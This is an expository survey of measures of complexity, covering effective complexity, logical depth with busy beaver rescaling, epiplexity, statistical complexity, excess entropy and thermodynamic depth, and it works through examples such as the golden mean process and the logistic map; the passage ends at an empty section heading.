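Ay and colleagues proved that a string $x$ must be extremely deep if its effective complexity exceeds a small threshold. The threshold is about the length of the shortest program that outputs $K(x)$, which is 30 or 40 bits for a billion-digit string, plus constants. Above it, the depth of $x$ exceeds $f(K(x))$ for every increasing computable function $f$ with a short program. One such function is a tower of powers, $n^{n^{n^{\cdots}}}$, of height $n$, which has more than $10^{153}$ digits for $n=4$. The theorem requires a technical condition that most strings meet.

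The proof shows that a string with a fast near-shortest program must have low effective complexity. Suppose $x$ has such a program, which finishes within $f(K(x))$ steps. Running all programs up to that length for that many steps produces a collection of outputs that includes $x$. A length limit and a time limit are enough to describe this collection, and it has so few members that its entropy is not much more than $K(x)$. The uniform ensemble on the collection is therefore simple and has nearly the smallest possible total information, so the effective complexity of $x$ is small.

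Below the threshold, a string can be as shallow as any other. Sequences of coin flips lie just below it and have almost the minimum depth. Ay and colleagues compare the sudden change in depth to a phase transition, like the freezing of water.

The theorem is awkward for the original idea because Gell-Mann's examples of complex things include the United States tax code. If some near-shortest program prints the text of the tax code within a computable time limit that is easy to describe, the text's effective complexity without constraints is only a few dozen bits plus a constant, however intricate the program is. By Bennett's slow growth law, a process that a computer can simulate within such a limit is very unlikely to produce a string deep enough to be an exception. Antunes and colleagues likewise report a belief that the most extreme strings of this kind cannot appear with high probability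 in a statistical experiment.

Gell-Mann attributed most of the effective complexity around us to "frozen accidents", chance events that later produce a great deal of regularity. One such accident seems to be why living things use left-handed amino acids. Under the unconstrained formal definition, the record of these accidents can be part of the address, along with random coin flips.

Constraints can put the accidents back into the regular part, but Ay and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem that limits how much this can raise effective complexity. Unless a string is astronomically deep, its effective complexity can exceed the threshold only by about the length of the constraints' description, provided the significance parameter is large enough to allow for that description. So for the objects that people are likely to study, almost all of the effective complexity comes from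 the investigator's list of important features. This supports McAllister's objection much more than the dry cleaner example does.

### The busy beaver rescaling

The threshold theorem connects high effective complexity with great depth, but it doesn't say that the two measures agree. They can't agree directly, because one is a number of bits and the other a number of steps. Antunes and colleagues convert steps into bits with the busy beaver function. $B(n)$ is the longest time that any program of at most $n$ bits runs before it halts, leaving out programs that never halt:

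$$B(n) = \max\{\,\text{time}(p) : |p| \le n,\ p \text{ halts}\,\}$$

This function grows faster than any computable function. If a computable function $f$ stayed above it, one could decide whether an $n$-bit program ever halts by running it for $f(n)$ steps, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The inverse, $B^{-1}(t)$, is the length of the shortest program that halts after at least $t$ steps. Applying the inverse to logical depth gives a rescaled depth, measured in bits:

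$$\text{depth}^B_c(x) = B^{-1}(\text{depth}_c(x))$$

Antunes and colleagues proved that for some constant $e$ and all sufficiently long strings $x$ of length $n$,

$$\text{depth}^B_{c+e\log n}(x) \le \text{soph}_c(x) + e\log n$$

$$\text{soph}_{c+e\log n}(x) \le \text{depth}^B_c(x) + e\log n$$

Effective complexity is close to sophistication in the same sense, so it also agrees with rescaled depth. Koppel had earlier proved a related equivalence for infinite sequences.

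The first inequality depends on the program $p$ in a two-part description halting on every input. A program that contains $p$ and the length of the data $d$ can run $p$ on every input of that length and find the longest running time. Such a program is only slightly longer than $p$, and one of similar length runs at least as long as $p$ does on $d$. The rescaled running time of the whole description is therefore at most about $|p|$.

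For the other inequality, suppose that $x$ has a near-shortest program of $k$ bits that halts within $B(l)$ steps. List the outputs of all $k$-bit programs in the order the programs halt, and insert a marker whenever an $l$-bit program halts. There are at most $2^l$ markers, and $x$ comes before the last one, so about $l$ bits specify the stretch between markers that contains $x$. This stretch is the model, and the position of $x$ in it is the data. A position in a longer stretch takes more bits to specify, but there are fewer long stretches, so identifying one takes fewer bits, and the total stays close to $k$ bits.

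Bédard explains the agreement by how a two-part description divides the computation. The data part only gives a position in a list, which is quick to look up, so all the slow computation must take place in the model. He adds that the model of a deep string consists essentially of information about which programs halt.

The result is impressive because it links ideas that arose independently. Bennett was considering the time needed to produce an object, while Kolmogorov and Koppel were considering the length of a description of its regularities. The theorem also includes an explicit rescaling and error, so the measures count as equivalent in the sense used here.

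### What the rescaling discards

The difficulty is that the busy beaver function grows so fast that its inverse hardly registers ordinary differences in running time. Suppose that an $i$-bit program runs for $B(i)$ steps, and let $f$ be any computable function. A fixed number of extra bits turns the program into one that runs for at least $f(B(i))$ steps. As Bédard puts it in a formula,

$$B(i + \text{constant}) \ge f(B(i))$$

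With $f(t)=2^t$, increasing the running time from $t$ to $2^t$ steps adds at most a constant to the rescaled depth. For any computable $f$, if a near-shortest program prints an $n$-digit string within $f(n)$ steps, the rescaled depth is at most of order $\log n$ plus a constant that depends on $f$. This is because a short program can compute $f(n)$ and then count up to it, and specifying $n$ takes about $\log n$ bits. The theorem's error is also of order $\log n$.

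| String | Effective complexity | Logical depth in steps | Rescaled depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion ones | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most | about a billion | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most |
| A billion fair coin flips | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most | about a billion | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most |
| First billion binary digits of π | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most | at most about $10^{12}$, times a constant | roughly 30 bits plus a constant, at most |

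The rescaled column no longer separates π from the other strings, and it would not do so even if π's digits took $2^{10^9}$ steps to compute. Rescaling also removes the distinction for Bennett's $N$-bit string, which is provably $2^N$-deep. The string's short definition limits its effective complexity to about $\log_2 N$ bits plus a constant, and its rescaled depth is similarly small because an exhaustive search finds it in a computable time. Measured in steps, its logical depth is still $2^N$, so logical depth and effective complexity differ sharply for this string.

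This also explains how Gell-Mann could use nuclear energy levels to contrast two measures that a theorem shows to be equivalent. Calculating these levels takes an enormous but computable number of steps, which the rescaling reduces almost to nothing. The theorem is informative only for strings whose computation runs longer than every computable limit that has a short description, whereas Bennett designed his measure with fossils and ephemerides in mind.

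### Where the agreement breaks down

The theorem also allows the significance parameter to shift by a multiple of $\log n$, and a small shift can matter a great deal. Antunes and colleagues proved that for some constant $e$ and every large $c$, there are infinitely many strings $x$ with

$$\text{soph}_c(x) - \text{soph}_{c+e\log c}(x) \ge \tfrac{3}{4}|x|$$

For such a string of a billion digits, allowing the two-part description to be a few bits longer reduces the sophistication by at least 750 million bits.

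The length of the shortest two-part description of a string $x$ depends on the limit placed on the length of the model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the curve relating the two can have almost any decreasing shape. For some strings it falls quickly to a level slightly above $K(x)$, stays there while the limit increases by hundreds of millions of bits, and then falls the rest of the way. The sophistication of such a string is small if the significance parameter is at least the gap between the flat part and $K(x)$, but huge if the parameter is slightly smaller than that gap.

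Antunes and colleagues conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the significance parameter. By the theorem, two such functions are close if shifts in that parameter are allowed. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow had earlier tried to get a single stable number by adding the significance parameter to the score as a penalty, but their coarse sophistication can also change drastically when the penalty's weight changes slightly.

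If the parameter may shift only by a constant, the equivalence fails. Some strings have a rescaled depth within a constant of their length, which is the most possible, while their sophistication stays below another constant no matter how long they are. This happens partly because the point where a two-part description divides into program and data carries some information that isn't counted in the description's length. Requiring programs to mark their own end removes this uncounted information, but infinitely many strings still have a sophistication that exceeds their rescaled depth by a fixed fraction of their length.

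Bédard found a different kind of failure by giving the computer auxiliary information, a second string that programs can read without adding to their length. His examples come from antistochastic strings, for which simple models are as unhelpful as possible. If such a string has a million digits and a Kolmogorov complexity of 800,000 bits, no model much simpler than 800,000 bits describes it more briefly than a plain list of its digits. Alexey Milovanov proved that any 800,000 of the digits, with a short hint, are still enough to recover the rest.

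We can cut the string into a piece $x$ of 600,000 digits and a piece $y$ of 400,000. Given $x$, another 200,000 bits are enough to determine $y$, so the sophistication of $y$ given $x$ is about 200,000 bits. But its rescaled depth given $x$ is about 800,000 bits, because recovering $y$ takes about as long as the longest-running halting program of 800,000 bits. The two values differ because $x$ contains information about which programs halt, which lets a 200,000-bit program run far longer before halting than any program of that length could without $x$.

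Bédard's analysis implies that the two values would agree again if the busy beaver function also covered programs with access to $x$. But with the ordinary function, only rescaled depth has a simple rule for pairs. For strings that meet a technical condition, the rescaled depth of a pair is approximately the larger of the depth of one member and the depth of the other given the first. Sophistication follows a distorted version of this rule.

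### Limits on computing time

Several researchers have changed the definition so that more ordinary objects can score high. Antunes and colleagues describe a version of sophistication that also requires a short program that halts on every input and computes the model from the string. Its values can be much larger than those of the usual version, and strings with large values occur with non-negligible probability in some statistical experiments.

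Another approach is to limit computing time. Gell-Mann and Lloyd had suggested limiting how long the ensemble's program may run, but Ay and colleagues left this limit out. A strict enough limit would block the proof of the threshold theorem, because collecting the outputs of all programs up to a given length takes at least exponential time.

Finzi and colleagues make a time limit central to a measure they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It applies to a random variable $X$, which in their applications is usually a whole dataset, rather than to a single string. A program $P$ counts as a model if, within $T(n)$ steps, it can both generate samples of $n$ bits and compute the probability of any given sample. Among these programs, let $P^*$ be the one that gives the shortest two-part description on average:

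$$P^* = \arg\min_P \{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

The epiplexity of $X$ is the length of $P^*$ in bits. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known.

Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and very low epiplexity, since a short program describes the uniform distribution. Simple repeating patterns are low on both. Epiplexity differs most from the older measures on pseudorandom generators, which stretch $k$ random bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most $k$, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about $k$ plus a constant. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is nearly $n$ and the epiplexity is nearly constant. The digits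 of π should also have low epiplexity, because a short program can compute them given enough time and, as far as anyone knows, a model with too little time can do little better than treat them as coin flips.

A time limit can also make more structure worth describing. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules repeatedly update a grid of cells, and groups of cells form shapes that move and collide in predictable ways. A computer with unlimited time can apply the rules at every step, so it doesn't need a description of the shapes. With less time, it may predict the grid better by learning the shapes and their behaviour, which takes a longer program than the rules do.

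Finzi and colleagues therefore accept that computation can create structure for a limited observer. Their example is AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of board games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both imply that AlphaZero gained almost no information, which Finzi and colleagues find clearly wrong. Bennett had required the opposite, that fast processes should not be able to raise a measure of complexity quickly.

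Epiplexity depends on the time limit much as effective complexity depends on the constraints, although a time limit is easier to state and justify than a list of important features. The repeated million-digit block is still a problem, because the total length is nearly the same whether the block is stored in the model's program or encoded in the data part. Since the definition uses the exact minimum of that total, a few bits of overhead determine whether the epiplexity is about a million bits or close to zero.

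Searching through all programs is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. Their simpler method plots a network's prediction error during training and measures the area between that curve and the final error. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The simpler method usually gives larger values, but the two often rank datasets similarly. The estimates tend to be higher for data that help a network with tasks unlike those it trained on, though a high value does not guarantee that the data will help with any particular task.

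What has been proved about epiplexity is much weaker than what the estimates suggest. Assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography does, Finzi and colleagues proved that some random variables have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as $\log n$, but the proof doesn't identify any of them. Their estimates for some natural data grow much faster, as a power of the amount of data.

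## Statistical complexity, the memory needed to predict a process

In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed statistical complexity, a measure for sources of data instead of single strings. It is how much an observer must remember about a source's past to predict its future as well as possible. The observer only has to get the probabilities right, not guess every symbol correctly. The definition doesn't refer to a universal computer, so it avoids the theorems that make Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth uncomputable. In *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, Crutchfield and Shalizi also doubt that everything in the world is really a step-by-step computer, since nature is at least parallel, continuous, noisy and quantum mechanical.

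### From pasts to causal states

Take a source that emits one symbol after another and whose statistics do not change over time. Two of its possible pasts, $u$ and $v$, belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

$$u \sim v \iff P(\text{future}\mid u) = P(\text{future}\mid v)$$

*Computational Mechanics* describes a way to picture the grouping in steps. The first step groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. The groups that remain in the limit are the causal states.

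These states form a machine. If an observer knows the current state, the next symbol settles which state follows, because two pasts that agree about the whole future still agree after the same symbol arrives. The states, the probabilities of the symbols in each, and the moves between states make up what researchers call the source's ε-machine. In the long run the machine spends a fixed share of its time in each state $S_i$, and the statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of those shares:

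$$C = -\sum_i P(S_i)\,\log_2 P(S_i)$$

*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) builds such machines for models of one-dimensional chains of spins, the tiny magnets of the Ising model. It distinguishes recurrent states, which a machine keeps returning to, from transient states, which an observer passes through while still working out which state the machine is in. Only the recurrent states count towards $C$.

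### Why no smaller memory will do

Crutchfield and Shalizi prove that no other set of states predicts equally well with less memory. Imagine a rival observer who sorts the possible pasts in some other way and keeps track only of the current group. If a group mixes pasts from two causal states, it mixes pasts that give different probabilities for the future, and the rival predicts worse than someone who knows the causal state. An equally good rival can therefore only cut the causal states into finer pieces. The rival's state $R$ then determines the causal state $S$, and a variable that another one determines cannot have the higher entropy:

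$$H(S) \le H(R)$$

In the words of *What Is a Macrostate?*, the causal states are the "coarsest possible" grouping that keeps all the predictive power.

The proof assumes that the rival predicts the whole future as well as the causal states do, because predicting only the next symbol may take fewer states. It also assumes that the rival works from observed pasts alone. A machine that only generates the right statistics can sometimes use less memory than any observer needs to predict them, as happens with the logistic map below.

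### Coins, cycles and the digits of π

Every past of a fair coin gives the same probabilities for the next flips, so the coin has one causal state and $C=0$. The same is true of a biased coin. A source that emits only ones has only one possible past, so $C=0$ there too. Like logical depth, statistical complexity is by definition low for both completely random and completely ordered processes.

Crutchfield and Shalizi also describe a machine with three hidden states arranged in a ring. At each step it either stays in its current state and emits a 0 or moves to the next one and emits a 1, with equal probability. The output has the same statistics as a fair coin, so the three hidden states reduce to one causal state, and the extra states do not increase the statistical complexity.

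A sequence that repeats after $P$ steps has $P$ equally likely causal states, one for each position in the cycle, so $C=\log_2 P$. This gives 10.8 bits for the 1,729-step cycle and zero for the constant sequence. $C$ measures the memory needed to track the current position in the cycle, not the length of the machine's description. A sequence that keeps repeating the same million coin flips therefore has a $C of only about 20 bits, although writing down its machine takes about a million bits.

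Statistical complexity has no value for a string without a source. The billion coin flips and the billion ones have obvious sources, but the digits of π do not. If we infer a source from how often each block of digits occurs, we get a fair coin and a score of zero. If the source repeats the first billion digits for ever, the score is about 30 bits, but so is the score for a particular record of a billion coin flips repeated for ever. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, think a measure should work this way because, in their view, our intuitions about complexity concern the underlying process and not the length of a description.

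Statistical complexity can depend enormously on the choice of source. The earlier string that repeats one block of a million coin flips could come from different sources. A source that always repeats that particular block has a statistical complexity of 20 bits. A source that first draws a block at random and then repeats it forever has a statistical complexity of a million bits, because the observer has to remember the whole block. Effective complexity is high for the first source and low for the second.

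### Two processes that tie on one measure and not on the other

Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, work through two simple sources that show what statistical complexity leaves out. The golden mean process never emits two zeros in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. (The name comes from the number of permitted strings, which grows by a factor approaching the golden ratio with each added symbol.) The last symbol is all that matters for prediction, so there are two causal states: A after a 1 and B after a 0. The source enters B from A half of the time and always leaves it at once, so it spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. Therefore

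$$C = \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 = \log_2 3 - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}$$

The next symbol is a fair coin flip in state A and certain in state B, so the entropy rate $h$ is 2/3 of a bit.

In the even process, 1s occur only in runs of even length. In state A, the source emits a 0 and stays in A, or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it must emit another 1 to complete the pair, and then it returns to A. The source again spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B, so the statistical complexity is again 0.918 bits and the entropy rate is again 2/3 of a bit.

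Excess entropy separates the two processes. It is the mutual information between the past and the future:

$$E = I(\text{past};\text{future})$$

A long block of $L$ symbols has an entropy of about $E + hL$, so $E$ is also what remains after subtracting the part that grows in proportion to $L$. The causal state contains everything in the past that bears on the future, so $E$ equals the information that the future shares with the causal state, and therefore can never exceed $C$.

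For the even process, an observer who sees only the future can work out the present state by counting the 1s before the next 0. The count is even in state A and odd in state B. The future therefore determines the state, so $E = C \approx 0.918$ bits.

For the golden mean process, a future that begins with a 0 reveals state A. But two futures in three begin with a 1, and these are equally likely to come from A and from B. Later symbols are no help, because the source is in state A after that 1 in either case. On average the future leaves 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the state, so

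$$E = \log_2 3 - \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.252 \text{ bits}$$

*Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) calls the difference $C-E$ a process's crypticity, the part of the stored information that no amount of later observation can recover. The even process has none, and the golden mean process has 2/3 of a bit. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) describes the gap between stored and communicated information as a long-standing puzzle.

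Predicting either process takes the same average memory, but the past constrains the future far more strongly in the even process. Whether the two processes count as equally structured therefore depends on which measure is used, even though both measures have a clear interpretation.

The argument from agreement gives excess entropy some support. Feldman and Crutchfield cite six works on it from 1983 to 1991, by several groups. Grassberger called it effective measure complexity, and Bialek and colleagues call it predictive information. *Information theory and learning* describes statistical complexity as very similar to predictive information, with excess entropy as the closer match. Yet the golden mean process has a statistical complexity more than three and a half times its excess entropy.

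The even process is also harder to measure from data. Blocks of two symbols reveal the golden mean process's only rule, but no finite block length captures the whole rule of the even process, because an observer who sees only ones cannot tell whether their number so far is odd or even. Crutchfield and Feldman's numerical estimate of its excess entropy was 0.902 bits, slightly below the exact 0.918. They also point out that any regularity an observer misses shows up as extra randomness. For example, someone who looks only at single symbols would estimate either process's entropy rate as 0.918 bits per symbol instead of 0.667.

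Even together, the two measures cannot distinguish some processes. There are essentially three distinct cycles of five binary digits, 11000, 10101 and 10000, and all have $C=E=\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits. Crutchfield and Feldman separate them with another quantity, transient information, which for cycles is the total uncertainty an observer goes through before finding the position in the cycle. Its values are 4.07, 4.87 and 5.27, respectively.

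Some sources have infinite excess entropy, but they can still be compared by how fast it grows with block length. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion spins. The coupling between neighbours was constant in the first chain and changed at random every 400,000 spins in the second. In the third, the couplings also changed, and distant spins influenced each other. Block entropy grew in proportion to block length in all three. The remainder after subtracting this linear part stayed constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically for the second, and grew as a power of the block length for the third. Observing for longer therefore keeps adding to what one can learn about the second and third chains, but not about the first.

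### The logistic map through two instruments

Both measures depend on how the observer turns a system into symbols. The logistic map is a standard example of chaos, in which a number between 0 and 1 changes at each step by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

If an instrument reports only whether $x_t$ is below or above 1/2, its readings have exactly the statistics of a fair coin, with an entropy rate of 1 bit, one causal state and $C=0$. An infinite sequence of these readings identifies the starting point, so they lose no information.

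Crutchfield and Shalizi move the dividing line to about 0.854, so that the instrument reports "a" below it and "b" above. The probabilities for the future now depend on how many a's have come since the last b. Each count $n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ is a separate causal state, with probability

$$P(n) = \frac{n+1}{2^{\,n+2}}$$

There are infinitely many of these states, and their entropy is about 2.711 bits. The entropy rate falls to 0.678 bits. The same map therefore looks less random and much more complex with the second instrument.

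Three hidden states, each corresponding to a range of $x$, are enough to generate the second instrument's readings. The map spends 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of its time in them, so their entropy is 1.5 bits. An observer who sees just the readings cannot always tell which hidden state the map is in, and has to store 2.711 bits to predict as well as possible. Even so, the past readings provide only about 0.147 bits of information about the future ones, a quantity called the excess entropy.

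For the logistic map, we can tell from the equation which instrument is better. A scientist measuring an unfamiliar system has no equation to consult, and may report a high complexity that comes from the instrument, not the system. *A comparative classification of complexity measures* applies many measures to the logistic map and classifies them partly by whether they rely on a division that loses no information.

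The two measures can also rank processes in opposite orders, which goes further than the tie between the golden mean and even processes. The alternating sequence 0101… has $C=E=1$ bit. The logistic map's readings from the second instrument have a higher statistical complexity, 2.71 bits, but a lower excess entropy, 0.15 bits, so no rescaling can reconcile the two measures. They weigh structure differently, but both are zero for the same processes, those with no structure. If the past and future share no information, every past gives the same probabilities for the future, so there is only one causal state. Conversely, a process with one causal state has no excess entropy.

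### Classical and quantum memory

Statistical complexity can jump when a process changes very slightly. If a coin in a box turns over with probability 0.49 each time the box is shaken, its present side slightly influences the next one. Heads and tails are therefore separate causal states, each with probability 1/2, and $C$ is 1 bit. At a probability of exactly 0.5, the influence disappears and $C$ drops to zero. The excess entropy, by contrast, is only 0.0003 bits at 0.49. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) objects that a process can approach total randomness while its statistical complexity keeps rising. The measure is zero for pure noise, as most researchers require, but it may be near its highest value for a process that is almost pure noise.

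The paper's remedy is to store the causal state in a quantum system. Each causal state gets its own quantum state, and these overlap to the extent that the futures of the causal states overlap. Since overlapping quantum states are partly indistinguishable, the store holds less information. Its size $C_q$ is the von Neumann entropy, the quantum counterpart of Shannon entropy, and it lies between the excess entropy and the classical value:

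$$E \le C_q \le C$$

For the coin in the box, $C_q$ is about 0.0015 bits, and it falls smoothly to zero as the turning probability approaches 0.5.

One might expect the quantum measure to shrink every value while leaving the order of processes alone. Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2016), in *The Ambiguity of Simplicity*, show that it does not. They take a one-dimensional Ising chain in a weak magnetic field and read its spins from left to right. The last spin contains all the useful information, so there are two causal states. Their formulas give these values at two temperatures, in units where the coupling between neighbours is 1:

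| Temperature | Statistical complexity | Quantum version | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.894 bits | 0.265 bits | 0.133 bits |
| 5 | 0.994 bits | 0.079 bits | 0.028 bits |

The cooler chain is simpler than the hotter one by the classical measure but more complex by the quantum measure. A better quantum encoding could not change the quantum ordering, because any encoding of the cooler chain needs at least its excess entropy, 0.133 bits, while the known encoding of the hotter chain needs only 0.079 bits.

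Aghamohammadi and colleagues also prove a general theorem. Suppose that two measures use the same continuous scale and that, for every value on it, some object has that value on both measures. Then the measures are either identical or rank some pair of objects in opposite order. To prove this, suppose the measures differ on an object $x$, with $F_1(x) > F_2(x)$. For any value $g$ strictly between the two, some object $y$ has the value $g$ on both measures, so $F_1$ ranks $x$ above $y$ and $F_2$ ranks $x$ below $y$.

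The theorem applies to any two of statistical complexity, quantum complexity and excess entropy, so it isn't specific to quantum mechanics. It applies because, for every value, there is a process for which all three measures equal that value. When two measures agree on such a set of processes but give different values for some other process, they must also rank some pair of processes differently.

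*Error-tolerant witnessing of divergences in classical and quantum statistical complexity* (2017) reports an experimental test in which researchers encoded the causal states of simulated Ising chains in the polarization of single photons. They determined the complexity of the resulting states at a range of temperatures, and found pairs of temperatures for which the classical and quantum measures rank the chains' complexity differently.

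Aghamohammadi and colleagues suggest that appeals to simplicity in physics may be fundamentally subjective, which seems stronger than their result supports. Each measure correctly gives the memory needed with one kind of hardware, so once the hardware is chosen, there is no ambiguity about which process is simpler. The reversal does mean that the answer depends on the hardware, much as logical depth depends on the choice of computer.

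### Measures that depend on disorder alone

The same examples help in judging the simpler measures that multiply order by disorder. The next table includes $h(1-h)$, which Feldman and Crutchfield obtained by correcting the measure of López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet.

| Process | Entropy rate $h$ | $h(1-h)$ | Statistical complexity | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
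| Cycle of 1,729 steps | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin with 17.4% heads | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even process | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Logistic map, line at 0.854 | 0.678 | 0.218 | 2.711 | 0.147 |

The biased coin, the golden mean process and the even process all get the same score on $h(1-h)$, although the coin has no memory. Feldman and Crutchfield call such a measure "over-universal". $h(1-h)$ is also positive for the biased coin, where both memory measures are zero, and zero for the long cycle, where both are positive.

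*A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, in which López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet proposed the original measure, notes that distributions with the same entropy can have different complexities. Among three outcomes, for example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135) both have an entropy of 1 bit, but their complexity scores are 0.17 and 0.29. However, Feldman and Crutchfield proved that for every one-dimensional chain of spins with finite-range interactions, whatever its structure, the score shrinks exponentially towards zero as the system grows. *Defining Complexity*, a commentary on an essay by Bennett, accepts their analysis but suggests that a different modification might repair the measure without reducing it to a function of randomness.

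Crutchfield and colleagues made a different objection to the formula $\Delta^\alpha(1-\Delta)^\beta$ of Shiner, Davison and Landsberg. If disorder $\Delta$ is a system's entropy divided by its entropy at thermal equilibrium, every system at equilibrium has $\Delta=1$ and a complexity of zero, so the formula cannot distinguish an ideal gas from a liquid crystal. It also assigns positive complexity to unconnected spins driven out of equilibrium by an outside energy source, even though the spins remain uncorrelated.

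Shiner, Davison and Landsberg replied in *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"* that a system can have several maximum entropies, depending on the question, and so several disorders. They said the unconnected spins should be compared with an equilibrium system of the same net magnetization, which makes the two entropies equal and the complexity zero, as their critics wanted. They also argued that, for Ising chains, excess entropy is itself a difference between two disorders. For a chain with interactions only between neighbours, excess entropy is the entropy of a single spin minus the entropy rate.

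The first reply works, but the hard part then becomes choosing a maximum entropy. The second does not extend to processes with longer memories. The golden mean and even processes both emit a 0 one time in three, so they have the same single-symbol entropy, 0.918 bits, and they also have the same entropy rate. Any formula that uses only those two numbers gives both processes the same score. Subtracting the entropy rate from the single-symbol entropy gives 0.252 bits for each, which is the right excess entropy for the golden mean process but far too low for the even process.

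A more practical defence is that the simple formula requires much less information about a system than $C$ or $E$. Shiner and his co-authors add that the supposedly exact measures are not unique either, since the "past" and "future" of spins on a two-dimensional grid can be defined in several ways.

Physicists still measure complexity as a product of order and disorder. *A Complexity-Based Approach to Quantum Observable Equilibration* (2025) applies this approach to how measurable quantities settle down in quantum systems. According to the paper, the classical version depends on the chosen description and scale of observation. The quantum version is zero at all times for every closed system in the paper, so it is of no use for them.

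## Thermodynamic depth, the entropy of the histories behind a state

In *Complexity as Thermodynamic Depth* (1988), Lloyd and Pagels proposed a physical counterpart to logical depth, meant to be calculated from measurements without reference to programs. They argued that an object's complexity depends on the process that brought it into existence. Crutchfield and Shalizi quote their description of thermodynamic depth as a measure of "how hard it is to put something together".

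Lloyd and Pagels claimed that thermodynamic depth is small for both completely ordered and completely random systems. They gave salt crystals, gases at thermal equilibrium and black holes as examples of shallow systems, and the self-assembly of protein complexes as a deep one. According to Wiesner and Ladyman, Lloyd and Pagels also wanted an object and its exact copy together to be hardly more complex than the object alone. Organisms should be very deep. Lloyd said on The Jim Rutt Show that the logical depth of a bacterium's metabolism is unclear, but that its thermodynamic depth must be enormous because billions of years of evolution went into it.

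### Counting the histories

An instrument with limited precision can distinguish only so many states of a system. Lloyd and Pagels call these macroscopic states. Each one groups many fine-grained states, and physicists call this grouping coarse-graining. Over time the system passes through a sequence of macroscopic states and ends in the present one, $M_0$.

Suppose that, among all the histories that end in the present state, the actual one had probability $p$. Its complexity is then $-k\log p$, where $k$ is any positive constant, as *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) restates the definition. The logarithm makes complexity additive, since the probabilities of two independent stages multiply and their logarithms add. With $k=1$ and logarithms to base 2, the average over all histories of $L$ states is a conditional entropy:

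$$D_L = H(M_{-L+1},\ldots,M_{-1}\mid M_0)$$

Shalizi (2010), in *Quantitative Complexity Measures*, describes thermodynamic depth as the number of bits needed to specify which history led the system to a given state. If the system can reach the state in only one way, the depth is zero. If 1,024 equally likely histories lead to it, the depth is 10 bits. Lloyd and Pagels reasoned that a process is complex if it had to exclude a wide range of alternatives.

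Grassberger reported their claim that this is the only correct measure, but admitted that he had trouble understanding their approach. He objected that a stone would be deeper than a plant. More histories lead to the stone, because it could be a petrified plant, while a plant cannot be a former stone. He also noted that the paper doesn't specify how far back the histories should go. Tracing each object back to its first blueprint might solve the problem, because a plant's blueprint dates from the origin of life while a stone may be its own. But it is not always clear what the blueprint is. Grassberger's table of complexity measures lists the task whose difficulty each one expresses, and has a question mark for thermodynamic depth.

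### The dive

The starting point matters because depth usually keeps growing as the history gets longer. Crutchfield and Shalizi therefore studied its rate of growth, which they call the dive, for processes whose statistics do not change over time.

Let $H_L$ be the entropy of a block of $L$ consecutive states. By the definition of conditional entropy, $D_L = H_L - H_1$. Extending the history by one state therefore adds

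$$D_L - D_{L-1} = H_L - H_{L-1}$$

This is the uncertainty about the oldest state in the block when all the later ones are known. Since the statistics do not change, every block of $L-1$ states has the same entropy, whether it leaves out the oldest state or the newest. The difference is therefore also the uncertainty about the newest state when all the earlier ones are known. As $L$ grows, this approaches the entropy rate $h$, so the dive $v$ is

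$$v = \lim_{L\to\infty}(D_L - D_{L-1}) = h$$

Depth therefore grows as fast as the process generates randomness, although Lloyd and Pagels had meant to discount randomness. Depth includes the part of a block's entropy that grows in proportion to $L$, and this part eventually outweighs the rest. Excess entropy avoids the problem by leaving that part out. *Information theory and learning* concludes that depth fails to separate complexity from randomness, and Wiesner and Ladyman likewise regard it as a measure of disorder, although its inventors intended it to measure history.

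Crutchfield and Shalizi's simplest example has three states, A, B and C. At each step the system moves to any of the three, including the one it is already in, with equal probability. The present state reveals nothing about the earlier ones, so

$$D_L = (L-1)\log_2 3$$

The system gains $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits, of depth at every step. After 100 steps it is 158.5 bits deep, and its depth grows without limit. Yet a sequence such as BBAC… from this source has no structure.

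### Merging and splitting states

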